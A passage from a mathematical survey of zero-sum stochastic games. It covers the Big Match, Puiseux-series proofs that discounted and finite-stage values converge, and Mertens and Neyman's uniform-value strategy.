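The third reply is the kind that defeats Markov strategies. Against it, player 1 plays T during the 1,000 stages of R with probability only about 0.099, and the later run of L brings the counter down until player 1 plays T and ends the game at 1. Alternating is much better for player 2, and it holds player 1 to exactly the amount the proof guarantees.

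The proof assigns the number

h(k) = k/(2(k+1))

to an open game with the counter at k, and assigns 1 or 0 to a game that has ended at that payoff. Suppose first that player 2 plays R. With probability 1/(k+1)² the game ends at 0, and otherwise the counter moves to k+1. The expected new number is

(1 − 1/(k+1)²) h(k+1) = h(k).

If player 2 plays L and k is at least 1, the expected new number is

1/(k+1)² + (1 − 1/(k+1)²) h(k−1) = h(k).

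At k = 0, player 1 plays T for certain, which gives 0 against R and 1 against L, so the expected number is still at least h(0) = 0. Therefore, no sequence of actions by player 2 can reduce the expected number below its starting value, h(M). Since h(k) is always below 1/2, after every stage the probability that the game has ended at 1, plus half the probability that it is still open, is at least h(M).

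It remains to check that an open game really pays about 1/2 per stage. The counter cannot fall below 0 while the game is open, so player 2 has played L at most M times more often than R. Over t open stages, player 1 has thus received at least (t−M)/2. Combining the two parts, Renault shows that the expected mean over n stages is at least

M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2n).

For M = 9, this is 0.45 − 4.5/n, and for M = 99 it is 0.495 − 49.5/n. With a larger M, the guarantee gets closer to 1/2 in the long run but needs more stages to become useful. The strategy does not use the stage number, and one choice of M works for every sufficiently large n. Since player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/2 by mixing evenly at every stage, the Big Match has a uniform value of 1/2.

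### All absorbing games, and the limits of the guarantee

Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, proved that v_n converges in every absorbing game. When both players have the same information, the infinitely repeated game also has a value, equal to that limit. Player 1 therefore has near-optimal strategies in all of these games, not only in the Big Match. For example, suppose the payment for B against R is α instead of 1, with α between 0 and 1. The discounted value is then α/(1+α) for every λ, and player 1's discounted-optimal probability of T again vanishes with λ. By Kohlberg's theorem, player 1 can still guarantee an average of almost α/(1+α) in all sufficiently long games.

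The Blackwell–Ferguson counter has no upper limit, so it requires more and more memory. Hansen and colleagues prove that no fixed number of memory states suffices in the Big Match if player 2 can see the current state, even if player 1 also knows the stage number. A Markov strategy is the case with one memory state. With several states, player 2 lists combinations of a late stage and a memory state at which player 1 is very unlikely to play T, and plays L only at those combinations. Repeating this produces longer and longer lists, each of which defines a reply. At any late stage, only a few of these replies can give player 1 a substantial expected payoff, so player 2 chooses at random among a large number of them.

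*The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* shows, however, that Player 1 can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 with a clock and two memory states, "may stop" and "continue", if its memory is private. Player 1 divides the game into blocks and starts each one in "may stop", where the chance of T follows a rising schedule. After each R, a private random draw may switch the memory to "continue" for the rest of the block. Averaged over these draws, each R multiplies the chance of T at a later stage by e^(−δ), and each L multiplies it by e^δ, for some small δ > 0, so the one hidden bit works like a counter of past L's and R's.

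These guarantees also depend on how payments are averaged over time. A long run of L barely lowers an average that starts at stage 1, because earlier payments from R make up for it. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, allows averages that place all their weight on longer and longer blocks of late stages, provided that shifting the payments by one stage leaves the average unchanged. Suppose player 2 draws a sequence in advance, with a small probability p of L at each stage. The probability that player 1 ever plays T against L is then at most p, but the sequence almost surely contains runs of L of every length. If the average counts only such runs, an open game is worth 0, and for a suitable sequence player 1 earns almost nothing.

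In that argument the average depends on player 1's strategy, but Neyman constructs a single average, fixed before the game, under which player 1 can guarantee no more than 0 and player 2 cannot hold the payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value under that average. This does not happen in finite one-player problems, where a stationary Blackwell optimal strategy is optimal for every average of this kind.

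### Playing against a stationary opponent

Every reply that defeats a Markov strategy with a finite total chance of T involves a switch from R to L. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) studies the case where player 2 must use the same mixed action at every stage, because of its link to robust Markov decision processes. In theseKinds of problems, a decision maker does not know the transition probabilities and prepares for the worst case, but nature chooses the probabilities once and for all.

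In the Big Match, the restriction removes the difficulty entirely. Player 1 plays T or B with equal probability at the first stage, then plays B forever. If player 2 plays L with probability q at every stage, an initial T has expected payoff q and playing B throughout has expected payoff 1−q, so the overall expected payoff is 1/2 for every q and every λ. This strategy places the even chance of T in the first stage, whereas the discounted strategy spreads it over about 1/λ stages.

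A third action for player 2 makes a single attempt inadequate. Call it W, for wait.

| | L | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1* | 0* | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

W gives a payoff of 1/2 and does not end the game, so v_λ is still 1/2 and the discounted-optimal strategies of the Big Match remain optimal. But suppose player 1 chooses between the two actions with equal probability in the first stage and then always plays B, while player 2 plays L and W with probability 1/2 each at every stage. The game ends in the first stage with probability 1/4, giving player 1 a payoff of 1. Otherwise player 1 receives an average of 1/4 from then on, so the expected payoff is 7/16 in the limit.

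Let N be the number of times that player 1 would play T if nothing ended the game, and let player 2 play W with probability w. The game survives N attempts with probability w^N. If player 2 plays R whenever it does not play W, player 1's limit payoff is (1 − w/2)E[w^N], where E denotes the expectation. If player 2 combines W with L instead, the limit payoff is 1 − (1 − w/2)E[w^N]. Both are at least 1/2 only if

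E[w^N] = 1/(2−w) for every w below 1.

This formula implies that N equals 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Player 1 can produce this distribution by tossing a fair coin before each stage, playing T after heads and switching permanently to B at the first tails. Grand-Clément and Vieille describe this strategy as an automaton with two internal states, which changes state regardless of either player's actions. If play stops at random with probability λ at each stage, the number of times the discounted strategy would play T before the stop has the same distribution in the limit as λ tends to 0.

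A Markov strategy cannot produce this distribution because it decides independently at each stage whether to play T. Let S be the expected number of attempts. The probability of making no attempt is then at most e^(−S), and this is what player 1 earns in the limit if player 2 always plays R. To earn about 1/2, player 1 needs S to be no larger than about 0.69. Now let player 2 play L with a small probability q and W otherwise. The limit payoff is at most

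1/2 − q(1−S)/2 + q²S/2,

which is below 1/2 for small q whenever S is less than 1. Choosing the better of these two replies, with q near 0.19, player 2 can hold every Markov strategy at least 0.013 below 1/2. With the coin tosses, S is 1 but the probability of making no attempt is still 1/2, because a second attempt is possible only after a first.

Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that automata of this kind suffice for a class of absorbing games in which play can end only if player 1 uses an action from one fixed set and player 2 uses an action from another. For any ε > 0, player 1 can repeat one mixed action for a random number of stages, then switch permanently to another, and come within ε of the value against every stationary opponent for all sufficiently small λ.

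The result does not extend to all absorbing games. In a variant of the game with W, W ends the game with 1/2 forever, whichever row player 1 chooses. The discounted value is again 1/2. Any strategy that ignores player 2's actions has some probability π of ever playing T if the game stays open. Against constant L, it earns π in the limit. Suppose instead that player 2 nearly always plays R and very rarely plays W. If the strategy would ever play T, it almost certainly does so before the first W, and the game ends at 0. Otherwise W eventually ends the game at 1/2, so the payoff is close to (1−π)/2. Constant L therefore holds player 1 to 1/3 or less if π is at most 1/3, and the mix of R and W does so if π is larger.

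The Blackwell–Ferguson counter still guarantees almost 1/2 in this game. Ending at 1/2 is always better for player 1 than the number h(k) in the proof, so W cannot reduce the guarantee. Watching also lets player 1 respond correctly to the opponent who nearly always plays R. The counter rises, T becomes rare, and the game most likely ends at 1/2.

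## Why discounted values converge: Bewley and Kohlberg, 1976

In the Big Match, the discounted value is 1/2 at every discount rate, so player 1 knows what to aim for. In most games v_λ changes with λ, and patient players have a common target only if v_λ converges as λ tends to 0. Shapley's theorem does not guarantee convergence. The values stay between the smallest and the largest payoff, so they converge along some sequences of discount rates tending to 0. But Shapley's equation can have many solutions at λ = 0, and the theorem does not rule out that v_λ keeps oscillating between two of them. Kohlberg's 1974 theorem on absorbing games covers only games in which the state changes at most once. With several nonabsorbing states, play can leave a state and return to it any number of times.

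Bewley and Kohlberg (1976), in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, proved that the values converge in every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. For small λ, the value from each state s is the sum of a series

v_λ(s) = r_0(s) + r_1(s) λ^(1/M) + r_2(s) λ^(2/M) + ...,

where M is a positive whole number, the same for all states. A series of this kind, in powers of λ^(1/M), is a Puiseux series. Every term except the first vanishes as λ tends to 0, so the limit value is r_0(s). In games with perfect information M can be 1, because there the discounted payoffs are ratios of polynomials in λ. Fractional powers appear only when the players move simultaneously.

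For small λ, each player has an optimal stationary strategy whose probabilities are also Puiseux series in λ, so these strategies converge too as λ tends to 0. The limit need not be a good strategy. In the Big Match, player 1's optimal probability of playing T is λ − λ² + ..., which tends to 0, so the limit strategy is always to play B, which is worthless.

### Optimality as a list of polynomial conditions

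The proof starts from the fact that one can write down what it means to solve a discounted game using only addition, multiplication and inequalities. Take a discount rate λ, a stationary strategy x for player 1, a stationary strategy y for player 2 and a number w(s) for each state. Renault lists the conditions:

- in each state, the probabilities in x and in y are nonnegative and add up to 1;
- in each state s, x secures at least w(s) against every column of the matrix in Shapley's equation, with w as the continuation value;
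- in each state s, y concedes at most w(s) against every row of the same matrix.

The last two conditions make w(s) the value of the matrix at s, so w solves Shapley's equation. For positive λ, the only solution is v_λ, so w = v_λ. Each condition compares polynomials in λ, x, y and w, and there are finitely many conditions because there are finitely many states and actions.

Renault's absorbing game, whose value is already known from Shapley's equation, shows what one can do with such a list.

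| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1* |
| B | 1* | 0* |

Let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. After T and L, the game is worth (1−λ)w. The conditions on player 1's strategy are

1 − p + p(1−λ)w ≥ w and p ≥ w,

and those on player 2's strategy are

1 − q + q(1−λ)w ≤ w and q ≤ w.

Now eliminate p. The left side of its first inequality falls as p rises, so if any p between w and 1 satisfies it, p = w does. Substituting p = w gives (1−λ)w² − 2w + 1 ≥ 0. In the same way, a suitable q exists only if q = w is suitable, which gives (1−λ)w² − 2w + 1 ≤ 0. What remains is a statement about λ and w alone:

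(1−λ)w² − 2w + 1 = 0, with w between 0 and 1.

For λ below 1, the only root in this range is the familiar value

v_λ = (1−√λ)/(1−λ) = 1/(1+√λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − ...,

a Puiseux series with M = 2. So is the optimal probability of B, which is 1 − v_λ = √λ/(1+√λ).

### From polynomials to a limit

A set is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it, or if it is a finite union of such sets. A function is semialgebraic if its graph is. The elimination of p and q is an example of the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which states that dropping some of the coordinates of a semialgebraic set leaves another semialgebraic set. For a general stochastic game, dropping x and y from the points that satisfy the conditions leaves the pairs (λ, v_λ), so the value is a semialgebraic function of λ, even when nobody can carry out the elimination by hand.

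Because v_λ(s) is a semialgebraic function of λ, it cannot oscillate between different limits as λ approaches 0. A semialgebraic subset of the line consists of finitely many points and intervals, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. Suppose that v_λ(s) had two different limits along two sequences of discount rates approaching 0, and let c be a number strictly between them. Then v_λ(s) would be above c at some discount rates arbitrarily close to 0 and below c at others. The set of λ with v_λ(s) > c would therefore have infinitely many separate pieces, so it could not be semialgebraic. The function sin(1/λ) oscillates in this way and is not semialgebraic.

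The series requires one more step. Near λ = 0, a semialgebraic function f satisfies an equation P(λ, f(λ)) = 0 for some nonzero polynomial P. By a theorem of Victor Puiseux from 1850, every continuous solution of such an equation is a Puiseux series near 0, possibly with finitely many negative powers. The square-root game shows where the fractions come from. With w = 1 − a, its equation becomes

(1−λ)a² + 2λa − λ = 0.

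If a behaves like cλ^e, the three terms have orders 2e, 1+e and 1. The lowest order must occur at least twice, because otherwise nothing would cancel the leading term, so 2e = 1 and e = 1/2. Negative powers of λ cannot occur in v_λ, because they would make it unbounded as λ → 0.

A player may have many optimal strategies at each λ and, without a rule for choosing one, may switch between them endlessly as λ falls. One rule is to take the optimal strategy with the smallest probability of the first action in the first state, then among those the one with the smallest probability of the next action, and so on. Polynomial conditions can express this rule, so each chosen probability is a semialgebraic function of λ. It therefore has a Puiseux series and, since it lies between 0 and 1, a limit as λ goes to 0. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) calls a family of such strategies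 an "optimal Puiseux strategy profile". Near λ = 0, each action in the profile has a probability that is either exactly 0 or close to cλ^e, with c > 0 and e ≥ 0.

Bewley and Kohlberg's own argument is shorter and more abstract. They used Tarski's principle, by which any statement about polynomial equations and inequalities, with any number of "for all" and "there exists", is true in every real closed field if it is true for the real numbers. A real closed field is an ordered number system in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Puiseux series form such a field, with a series counted as positive when its first nonzero coefficient is positive. For a fixed number of states and actions, Shapley's theorem is a statement to which Tarski's principle applies: for every λ above 0 and at most 1, there exist x, y and w that meet the conditions.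 The theorem therefore also holds for Puiseux series. Taking λ to be the variable of the series gives x, y and w that are themselves Puiseux series in λ.

The argument depends more on the absence of oscillation than on polynomials. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) extends the approach to payoffs and transitions from larger classes of functions with similarly tame graphs.

### How slow a square root is

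Attia and colleagues credit Kohlberg's 1974 article with an example whose value is also (1−√λ)/(1−λ). They cite it because the value has no finite slope at λ = 0. As λ approaches 0, the ratio (v_λ − v_0)/λ is close to −1/√λ and decreases without bound. At λ = 1/10,000 it is about −99. The value of such a game therefore has no first-order approximation in λ like the one that Mills's theorem provides for matrix games.

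The slow convergence depends on the absorbing 0 in the square-root game. If the players could continue after B and R, with a payoff of 0 for that stage, the value would be 1/(1+λ). At λ = 0.01 that is about 0.990, compared with 0.909 in the original game. Both players would then mix evenly at every λ, and a mismatch would give player 1 a payoff of 0 for only that stage.

Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, links the fractional powers of λ to whether the players have optimal stationary strategies. If player 1 commits to a stationary strategy that is optimal for the average payoff, player 2 faces a one-player problem. The discounted value of that problem is a ratio of polynomials in λ near 0, so it differs from its limit by at most Cλ for some constant C, and player 1 secures at least v_0 − Cλ. If both players have such strategies, the same reasoning from player 2's side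 shows that v_λ has no terms in fractional powers of λ with exponents below 1. In the square-root game, v_λ falls short of 1 by about √λ, so player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy for the average payoff. The converse is false, since the value of the Big Match is constant in λ and so has no fractional powers, yet player 1 has no good stationary strategy there.

Square roots also arise when play can move back and forth between states. Attia and colleagues describe a game with two nonabsorbing states from Bewley and Kohlberg's later work. The rules in state 1 are as follows.

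| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, stay in state 1 | 0, go to state 2 |
| B | 0, go to state 2 | 0, then 1 forever |

State 2 is the mirror image, with every payoff negated and with moves to state 1 in place of moves to state 2. If v is the value from state 1, the value from state 2 is −v. With u = (1−λ)v, Shapley's equation becomes

(4−λ)u² + λ(2−λ)u = λ(1−λ)²,

so v is about √λ/2 for small λ, and the limit value is 0 from both states. In *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018), Luc Attia and Miquel Oliu-Barton derive the same limit, and an error of order √λ at most, from a single determinant. Player 1's probability of B in state 1 is about √λ, and in state 2 it also tends to 0, so the limit strategy always plays T. Player 2 can answer with R in state 1 and L in state 2, and player 1 then receives −1 forever. The strategies converge as the theorem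 promises, but to one that guarantees only the lowest payoff in the game.

### The same limit for long finite games

Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the n-stage value v_n tends to the same limit as v_λ. Renault gives a short proof, which he attributes with some hesitation to Neyman. The proof compares v_n with w_n, the discounted value at λ = 1/n.

At discount rate 1/(n+1), the current stage has weight 1/(n+1) and the future has weight n/(n+1), exactly as at the start of a game with n+1 stages. The two matrix games differ only in their continuation values, which are w_{n+1} in the discounted game and v_n in the finite one. By the bound for matrix games, the distance between v_{n+1} and w_{n+1} is at most n/(n+1) times the distance between v_n and w_{n+1}. If d_n denotes the largest difference between v_n and w_n over all states, and |w_{n+1} − w_n| the largest change in w, it follows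 that

(n+1)d_{n+1} ≤ n d_n + n|w_{n+1} − w_n|.

Both games last a single stage when n = 1, so d_1 = 0. Adding the inequalities for n = 1 to m shows that d_{m+1} is at most the sum of the terms n|w_{n+1} − w_n|, divided by m+1.

Here the proof needs more than the convergence of v_λ, because a convergent sequence can still have many large differences between consecutive terms. The Puiseux series bounds the slope of v_λ by a constant times λ^(1/M − 1), and 1/n and 1/(n+1) differ by less than 1/n². So |w_{n+1} − w_n| is at most a constant times n^(−1−1/M). The terms in the sum are then at most a constant times n^(−1/M), and their average tends to 0.

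In the square-root game, the recursion is v_{n+1} = 1/(2 − n v_n/(n+1)), starting from v_1 = 1/2.

| n | n-stage value | Discounted value at λ = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.99007 | 0.99010 |

Both columns behave like 1 − 1/√n, and the gap between them is only about 1/(4n).

The n-stage values need not have a Puiseux series. Renault mentions an example of Bewley and Kohlberg in which v_n behaves like (ln n)/n. The total payoff n·v_n then grows like ln n, which is slower than every positive power of n, so no series in fractional powers can match it. In a second 1976 paper, *The Asymptotic Solution of a Recursion Equation Occurring in Stochastic Games*, Bewley and Kohlberg showed that a series in fractional powers of n always approximates the total payoff with an error of at most order ln n.

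The link between the two limits also holds in games that the algebraic proof does not cover. According to *Limit value in stochastic games*, Ziliotto proved in 2016 that in general stochastic games v_n converges uniformly if and only if v_λ does.

### Oliu-Barton's proof by orders of magnitude

The algebraic proof shows that v_λ cannot oscillate, but it explains little about how the players achieve the limit. Oliu-Barton's *The asymptotic value in finite stochastic games* (2012, journal version 2014) gives a proof that compares small probabilities instead of using the elimination theorem.

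When both players use stationary strategies, the state moves at random according to fixed probabilities, and the discounted payoff depends on the share of discounted time spent in each state. Building on an observation of Eilon Solan, Oliu-Barton writes this payoff as a ratio of two polynomials in λ and player 1's action probabilities. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each term is a positive constant times a power of λ times a product of action probabilities, apart from factors of 1 − λ, which tend to 1. The terms therefore cannot cancel, and the limit of the ratio depends only on the largest terms.

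In the square-root game, let b be the probability of B. Player 1's payoff is

b/(b + λ(1−b)) against constant L, and 1 − b against constant R.

The first of these depends on whether b or λ is larger. With b close to cλ^e, the limits are as follows.

| Exponent e | Against L | Against R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 − c |
| between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | c/(1+c) | 1 |
| above 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 achieves the limit value as λ tends to 0 by playing B with probability b = λ^p at each stage, for any exponent p strictly between 0 and 1. B must be rare enough that it hardly ever coincides with R, but the game lasts about 1/λ stages, so player 1 must still be almost certain to play B before it ends. For small b, player 1 loses about λ/b against L and b against R. The best compromise at a given λ is b = √λ, which makes these losses equal. At λ = 1/10,000, player 1 loses about 1 per cent against either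 action with b = 0.01, but 0.1 per cent against L and 10 per cent against R with b = 0.1.

In the Big Match, player 1 guarantees 1/2 in the limit only if the leading term of the probability of T has exponent e = 1 and coefficient c = 1. Any other choice earns less than 1/2 in the limit against either constant L or constant R.

For a general game, Oliu-Barton takes a sequence of discount rates along which v_λ(s) tends to its upper limit, the largest number it approaches along any sequence. Player 1 uses an optimal stationary strategy at each rate. Only finitely many terms can occur in the payoff ratios, so there is a subsequence along which the ratio of any two terms converges, possibly to 0 or infinity. These limits determine the limit payoff against each stationary reply.

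The next step is to find, for every action in every state, a constant c > 0 and an exponent e ≥ 0 such that probabilities proportional to cλ^e reproduce all these limits. A ratio that tends to 0 gives a strict linear inequality in the exponents. A ratio that tends to a positive number gives a linear equation in the exponents and another in the logarithms of the constants. By a standard theorem on linear systems, if these conditions had no solution, some combination of them would give a contradiction. Multiplying the corresponding ratios along the original sequence shows that no such combination exists.

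The new strategy is defined for every λ, not just along the sequence. Against each pure stationary reply, its payoff converges as λ → 0 to a limit at least as large as the upper limit of v_λ(s). Player 2 has finitely many such replies, and every stationary strategy has a best reply among them. So for any ε > 0, player 1 secures at least the upper limit minus ε at every sufficiently small λ. The lower limit of v_λ(s) is therefore at least the upper limit, so the values converge.

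This proof gives more information about play, because it describes a near-optimal strategy by two numbers per action. One of them, the exponent e, gives the time scale on which player 1 uses the action. If e = 1/2, player 1 uses it about once in 1/√λ visits to the state. The exponents can be chosen as fractions with a common denominator, whose bound depends only on the number of states and of player 1's actions. Solan and Nicolas Vieille had already derived the existence of such strategies in 2010 from Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem, which Oliu-Barton's proof does not need. However, his proof does not give the exact expansion of v_λ. In the square-root game it shows that b/λ tends to infinity and b to 0, but not that b²/λ tends to 1, so it cannot distinguish the exponent 1/2 from 1/3. The method also requires finitely many terms and replies, and with infinitely many actions the values can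 fail to converge.

Szczechla and colleagues (1997), in *On the Puiseux Series Expansion of the Limit Discount Equation of Stochastic Games*, also prove convergence, using the geometry of complex analytic varieties. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, prove it with a determinant formula for the value. In their work on Shapley–Snow kernels, Attia and Oliu-Barton also show that the distance between v_λ and its limit is at most a constant times λ^(1/a), where a is at most the product, over all states, of the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. For an absorbing game with two actions per player, a is at most 2, so no such game converges at a slower rate than the square-root game.

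## Strategies that stay good in every long game: Mertens and Neyman, 1981

By Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem, a player who knows the discount rate can secure almost the same amount at every small rate, but the strategy may depend heavily on the rate. In the Big Match, a stationary strategy tuned to one rate does badly at a much smaller one. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that players do not need to know the rate, and they announced the result in a two-page paper, *Stochastic games have a value* (1982).

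A number v is the uniform value of a game if, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a single strategy that keeps the expected mean payoff over n stages at least v − ε, and player 2 has one that keeps it at most v + ε, for every sufficiently large n and every reply by the opponent. Player 1 must choose the strategy before learning n, while player 2 may know both n and that strategy when replying. Mertens and Neyman proved that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value from each initial state, equal to the limit of v_λ. The same strategies are nearly optimal at every small discount rate, and Attia and Oliu-Barton include in their statement of the theorem that they are also nearly optimal in the infinite game. In general, ε cannot be replaced by 0, since even Renault's one-player example has no strategy that is exactly optimal in all long games.

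### The strategy

The proof is constructive. In Renault's version, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and player 1 keeps an account d_t, which determines a discount rate λ_t for the current stage.

1. Choose a small initial rate λ_1 and a function D that rises to infinity as λ falls to 0. Start the account at d_1 = D(λ_1).
2. At stage t, in state s_t, play the mixed action that is optimal there in the game with discount rate λ_t.
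3. After seeing the payment g_t and the next state, calculate the surplus g_t − v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}), which is the payment minus the value of the new position. Add the surplus plus 4ε to the account. If this leaves less than d_1, reset the account to d_1.
4. Take as λ_{t+1} the rate for which D(λ_{t+1}) equals the new balance, and return to step 2.

After good payoffs, the balance is high and λ_t is low, so player 1 plays patiently. After poor payoffs, λ_t rises and player 1 gives more weight to immediate payoffs. The rate stays positive and never exceeds λ_1.

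In the Big Match, v_λ is always 1/2 and one can use D(λ) = 1/√λ, so λ_t = 1/d_t². The optimal probability of T at that rate is λ/(1+λ), or

1/(d_t² + 1).

While player 1 plays B, the account rises by 1/2 + 4ε when player 2 plays R and falls by 1/2 − 4ε when player 2 plays L, unless it is already at its floor. The account is nearly the Blackwell–Ferguson counter, with steps half as large and a slight upward drift.

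The same procedure gives a much simpler strategy in Renault's square-root game. Until the game ends, player 1 receives 0 in a position worth almost 1, so the account stays at its floor and the rate stays at λ_1. Player 1 therefore plays B with the same small probability, √λ_1/(1+√λ_1), at every stage, which is the repair that worked for this game at the outset.

### Why the account works

Because player 1 plays optimally for the rate λ_t, the inequality from the proof of Shapley's theorem holds at each stage. Rearranged, it is

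E[v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1})] ≥ v_{λ_t}(s_t) − λ_t E[g_t − v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1})],

where E is the expectation given the history up to stage t. The position may lose value on average, but by no more than λ_t times the expected surplus, and the surplus also goes into the account. The proof sets the loss against the increase in the account. It uses the function

φ(λ) = ∫_0^λ D(y) dy − λD(λ),

which is 0 at λ = 0 and falls by about λ_t when the account rises by one unit. Now consider

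Z_t = v_{λ_t}(s_t) − φ(λ_t).

During stage t, the first term loses at most λ_t times the surplus on average, while the second gains about λ_t times the surplus plus 4ελ_t, so the net gain is at least about 4ελ_t. Two errors can each reduce this gain by at most ελ_t. One arises because the discount rate used to value the position changes from λ_t to λ_{t+1}, and the other because φ is not exactly linear in the account. So Z_t rises by at least 2ελ_t on average.

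To keep the first error this small, the proof needs a property of the path of v_λ. Suppose that the slope of v_λ is at most ψ(λ) in absolute value, in every state. Renault uses

D(λ) = (12/ε) ∫_λ^{λ_0} ψ(s)/s ds + 1/√λ,

where λ_0 is a small fixed rate above λ_1. With this choice, a change of one unit in the account moves v_λ by only a small fraction of ελ. But φ(λ_1) must also be small, which requires the area under D near 0 to be finite. Exchanging the order of integration shows that the first term of D contributes an area of (12/ε) ∫ψ(s) ds, taken from 0 to λ_0. The proof therefore works if ψ has a finite integral, which means that the rises and falls of v_λ add up to a finite total as λ tends to 0.

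The Bewley–Kohlberg expansion bounds the slope of v_λ by Cλ^(1/M − 1), whose integral from 0 to λ is CMλ^(1/M), so v_λ has finite total variation near 0. Convergence of v_λ alone would not guarantee this. For example, sin(ln λ)/ln λ tends to 0 with λ, but its swings shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., so their sum is infinite. According to *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions* (2016), the construction also works with another family of functions w_λ in place of v_λ, provided the family meets two conditions. For v_λ, one follows from finite total variation and the other from Shapley's equation.

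The rest is bookkeeping. Since Z_t does not fall on average and φ is never negative, the expected value of the position, v_{λ_t}(s_t), is at least v_{λ_1}(s_1) − φ(λ_1) at every stage. Since Z_t cannot exceed 1, its total gain is bounded, and this limits the expected number of stages at which the account is at its floor to 1/(ελ_1), however long the game lasts. When no reset takes place, the payment equals

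v_{λ_t}(s_{t+1}) + (d_{t+1} − d_t) − 4ε.

Over n stages the changes in the account add up to d_{n+1} − d_1, which is never negative. The mean payment is therefore at least the average value of the positions minus 4ε and corrections, mostly for the resets, that become negligible as n grows. Renault adds up all the errors and shows that the mean payment is at least v − 8ε for every sufficiently large n, whatever player 2 does.

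This proof covers general games, and its bounds for the Big Match are weaker than those of a strategy designed for that game. With ε = 0.01, its conditions require an initial balance of about 7,200, and the correction for the resets falls below ε only after about 5 × 10^11 stages. The strategy then guarantees 0.42. The Blackwell–Ferguson counter with M = 99 guarantees 0.49 after 9,900 stages.

### What a limit strategy leaves out

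A limit strategy keeps only the limit of the discounted-optimal strategies as λ falls to 0. In the Big Match, that limit doesn't show how quickly T should become rare as λ falls. Mertens and Neyman instead use the whole family of discounted-optimal strategies near λ = 0, raising and lowering λ in response to the payoffs. The past affects play only through the current state and one number, the account, but *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) points out that this is enough to make the strategy non-Markov in general.

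The same paper also uses the theorem to show that if both players use such strategies, the mean payment is close to v after the first tenth of a very long game, after the first half and at the end. This holds because the first tenth is itself a long game. Convergence of v_n alone does not imply this, since it concerns only the total at the end.

### Other stage weights

Discounting and n-stage means are two ways of weighting the payments. More generally, let stage m have weight w_m, where the weights add up to 1 and never increase. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, extends the uniform value to all such weights with the identity

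Σ w_m g_m = Σ m(w_m − w_{m+1}) · (mean of the first m payments).

The coefficients m(w_m − w_{m+1}) are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each weighted payoff is an average of the mean payoffs over the first m stages. The coefficients for m below N add up to at most (N−1)w_1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a strategy that guarantees v − ε in every game of N or more stages therefore guarantees at least v − ε − (N−1)w_1 in the weighted game. The same strategy guarantees nearly v for all nonincreasing weights with a small enough first weight.

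If weights may also rise, a small maximum weight is not enough. For the payments 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., equal weights on many odd stages give 1 and equal weights on many even stages give 0. Ziliotto measures the irregularity of the weights by

I_p = Σ |w_{m+1}^p − w_m^p|

for some p > 0. When the weights are small, a smaller p makes each jump count for more. The right p depends on the game. Let s be the exponent of the first nonconstant term in the expansion of v_λ, so that s = 1/2 in the square-root game. Ziliotto proves that the value of the weighted game tends to the uniform value as I_s tends to 0. This covers, for example, games in which only stages l+1 to l+n count, with weight 1/n each: I_s is at most 2n^(−s), wherever the block starts.

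An example with s = 1/2 shows that the condition is tight.

| | State 1, L | State 1, R | State 2, L | State 2, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, stay | 1, go to 2 | 0, stay | 0, go to 1 |
| M | 0, stay | 0, stay | 0, stay | 0, stay |
| B | 1, go to 2 | 1 forever | 0, go to 1 | 0 forever |

With discounting, T is always at least as good as M, and the limit value is 1/2 from both states. Now suppose the weight is 10^(−8) on each stage in a million blocks of 100 stages, and 0 on the gaps of 10^10 stages between blocks. Then I_1 is about 0.02, while I_{1/2} is about 200.

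These gaps give player 1 time to recover. In state 1, player 1 can stay there during a gap by playing M, without losing anything. In state 2, playing B with probability 10^(−8) at each stage of the gap almost certainly returns the game to state 1, and the risk of ending at 0 forever is at most about 0.01 over all the gaps together. While a block counts, player 1 plays B with probability 10^(−4) in state 1. Against L, this rarely moves the game to state 2. Player 2 can force the move by playing R, but each attempt has a 10^(−4) chance of ending the game at 1. To spoil a tenth of the blocks, player 2 would need 100,000 attempts and would almost certainly end the game at 1 first. Player 1 therefore secures nearly 1 from state 1, about twice the uniform value. Larger versions bring the value arbitrarily close to 1 while I_1 tends to 0, and Ziliotto adjusts the weights to obtain the same failure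 for every p above 1/2.

Absorbing games are easier, because play can never return to a state that it has left. Ziliotto proves that their weighted values converge whenever the largest weight tends to 0. But there may be no single strategy that is good for all these weights. In the Big Match, the value is close to 1/2 for any long block of stages, but no single strategy of player 1 guarantees a positive amount in all such blocks. This is again because chance runs of L defeat player 1 when only late stages count.

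### A stable choice for every impatient valuation

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, returns to nonincreasing weights, which he calls impatient valuations, and asks how strategies can vary with them. He is motivated by the fact that nobody knows a discount rate exactly, and the members of a government or firm may disagree about it.

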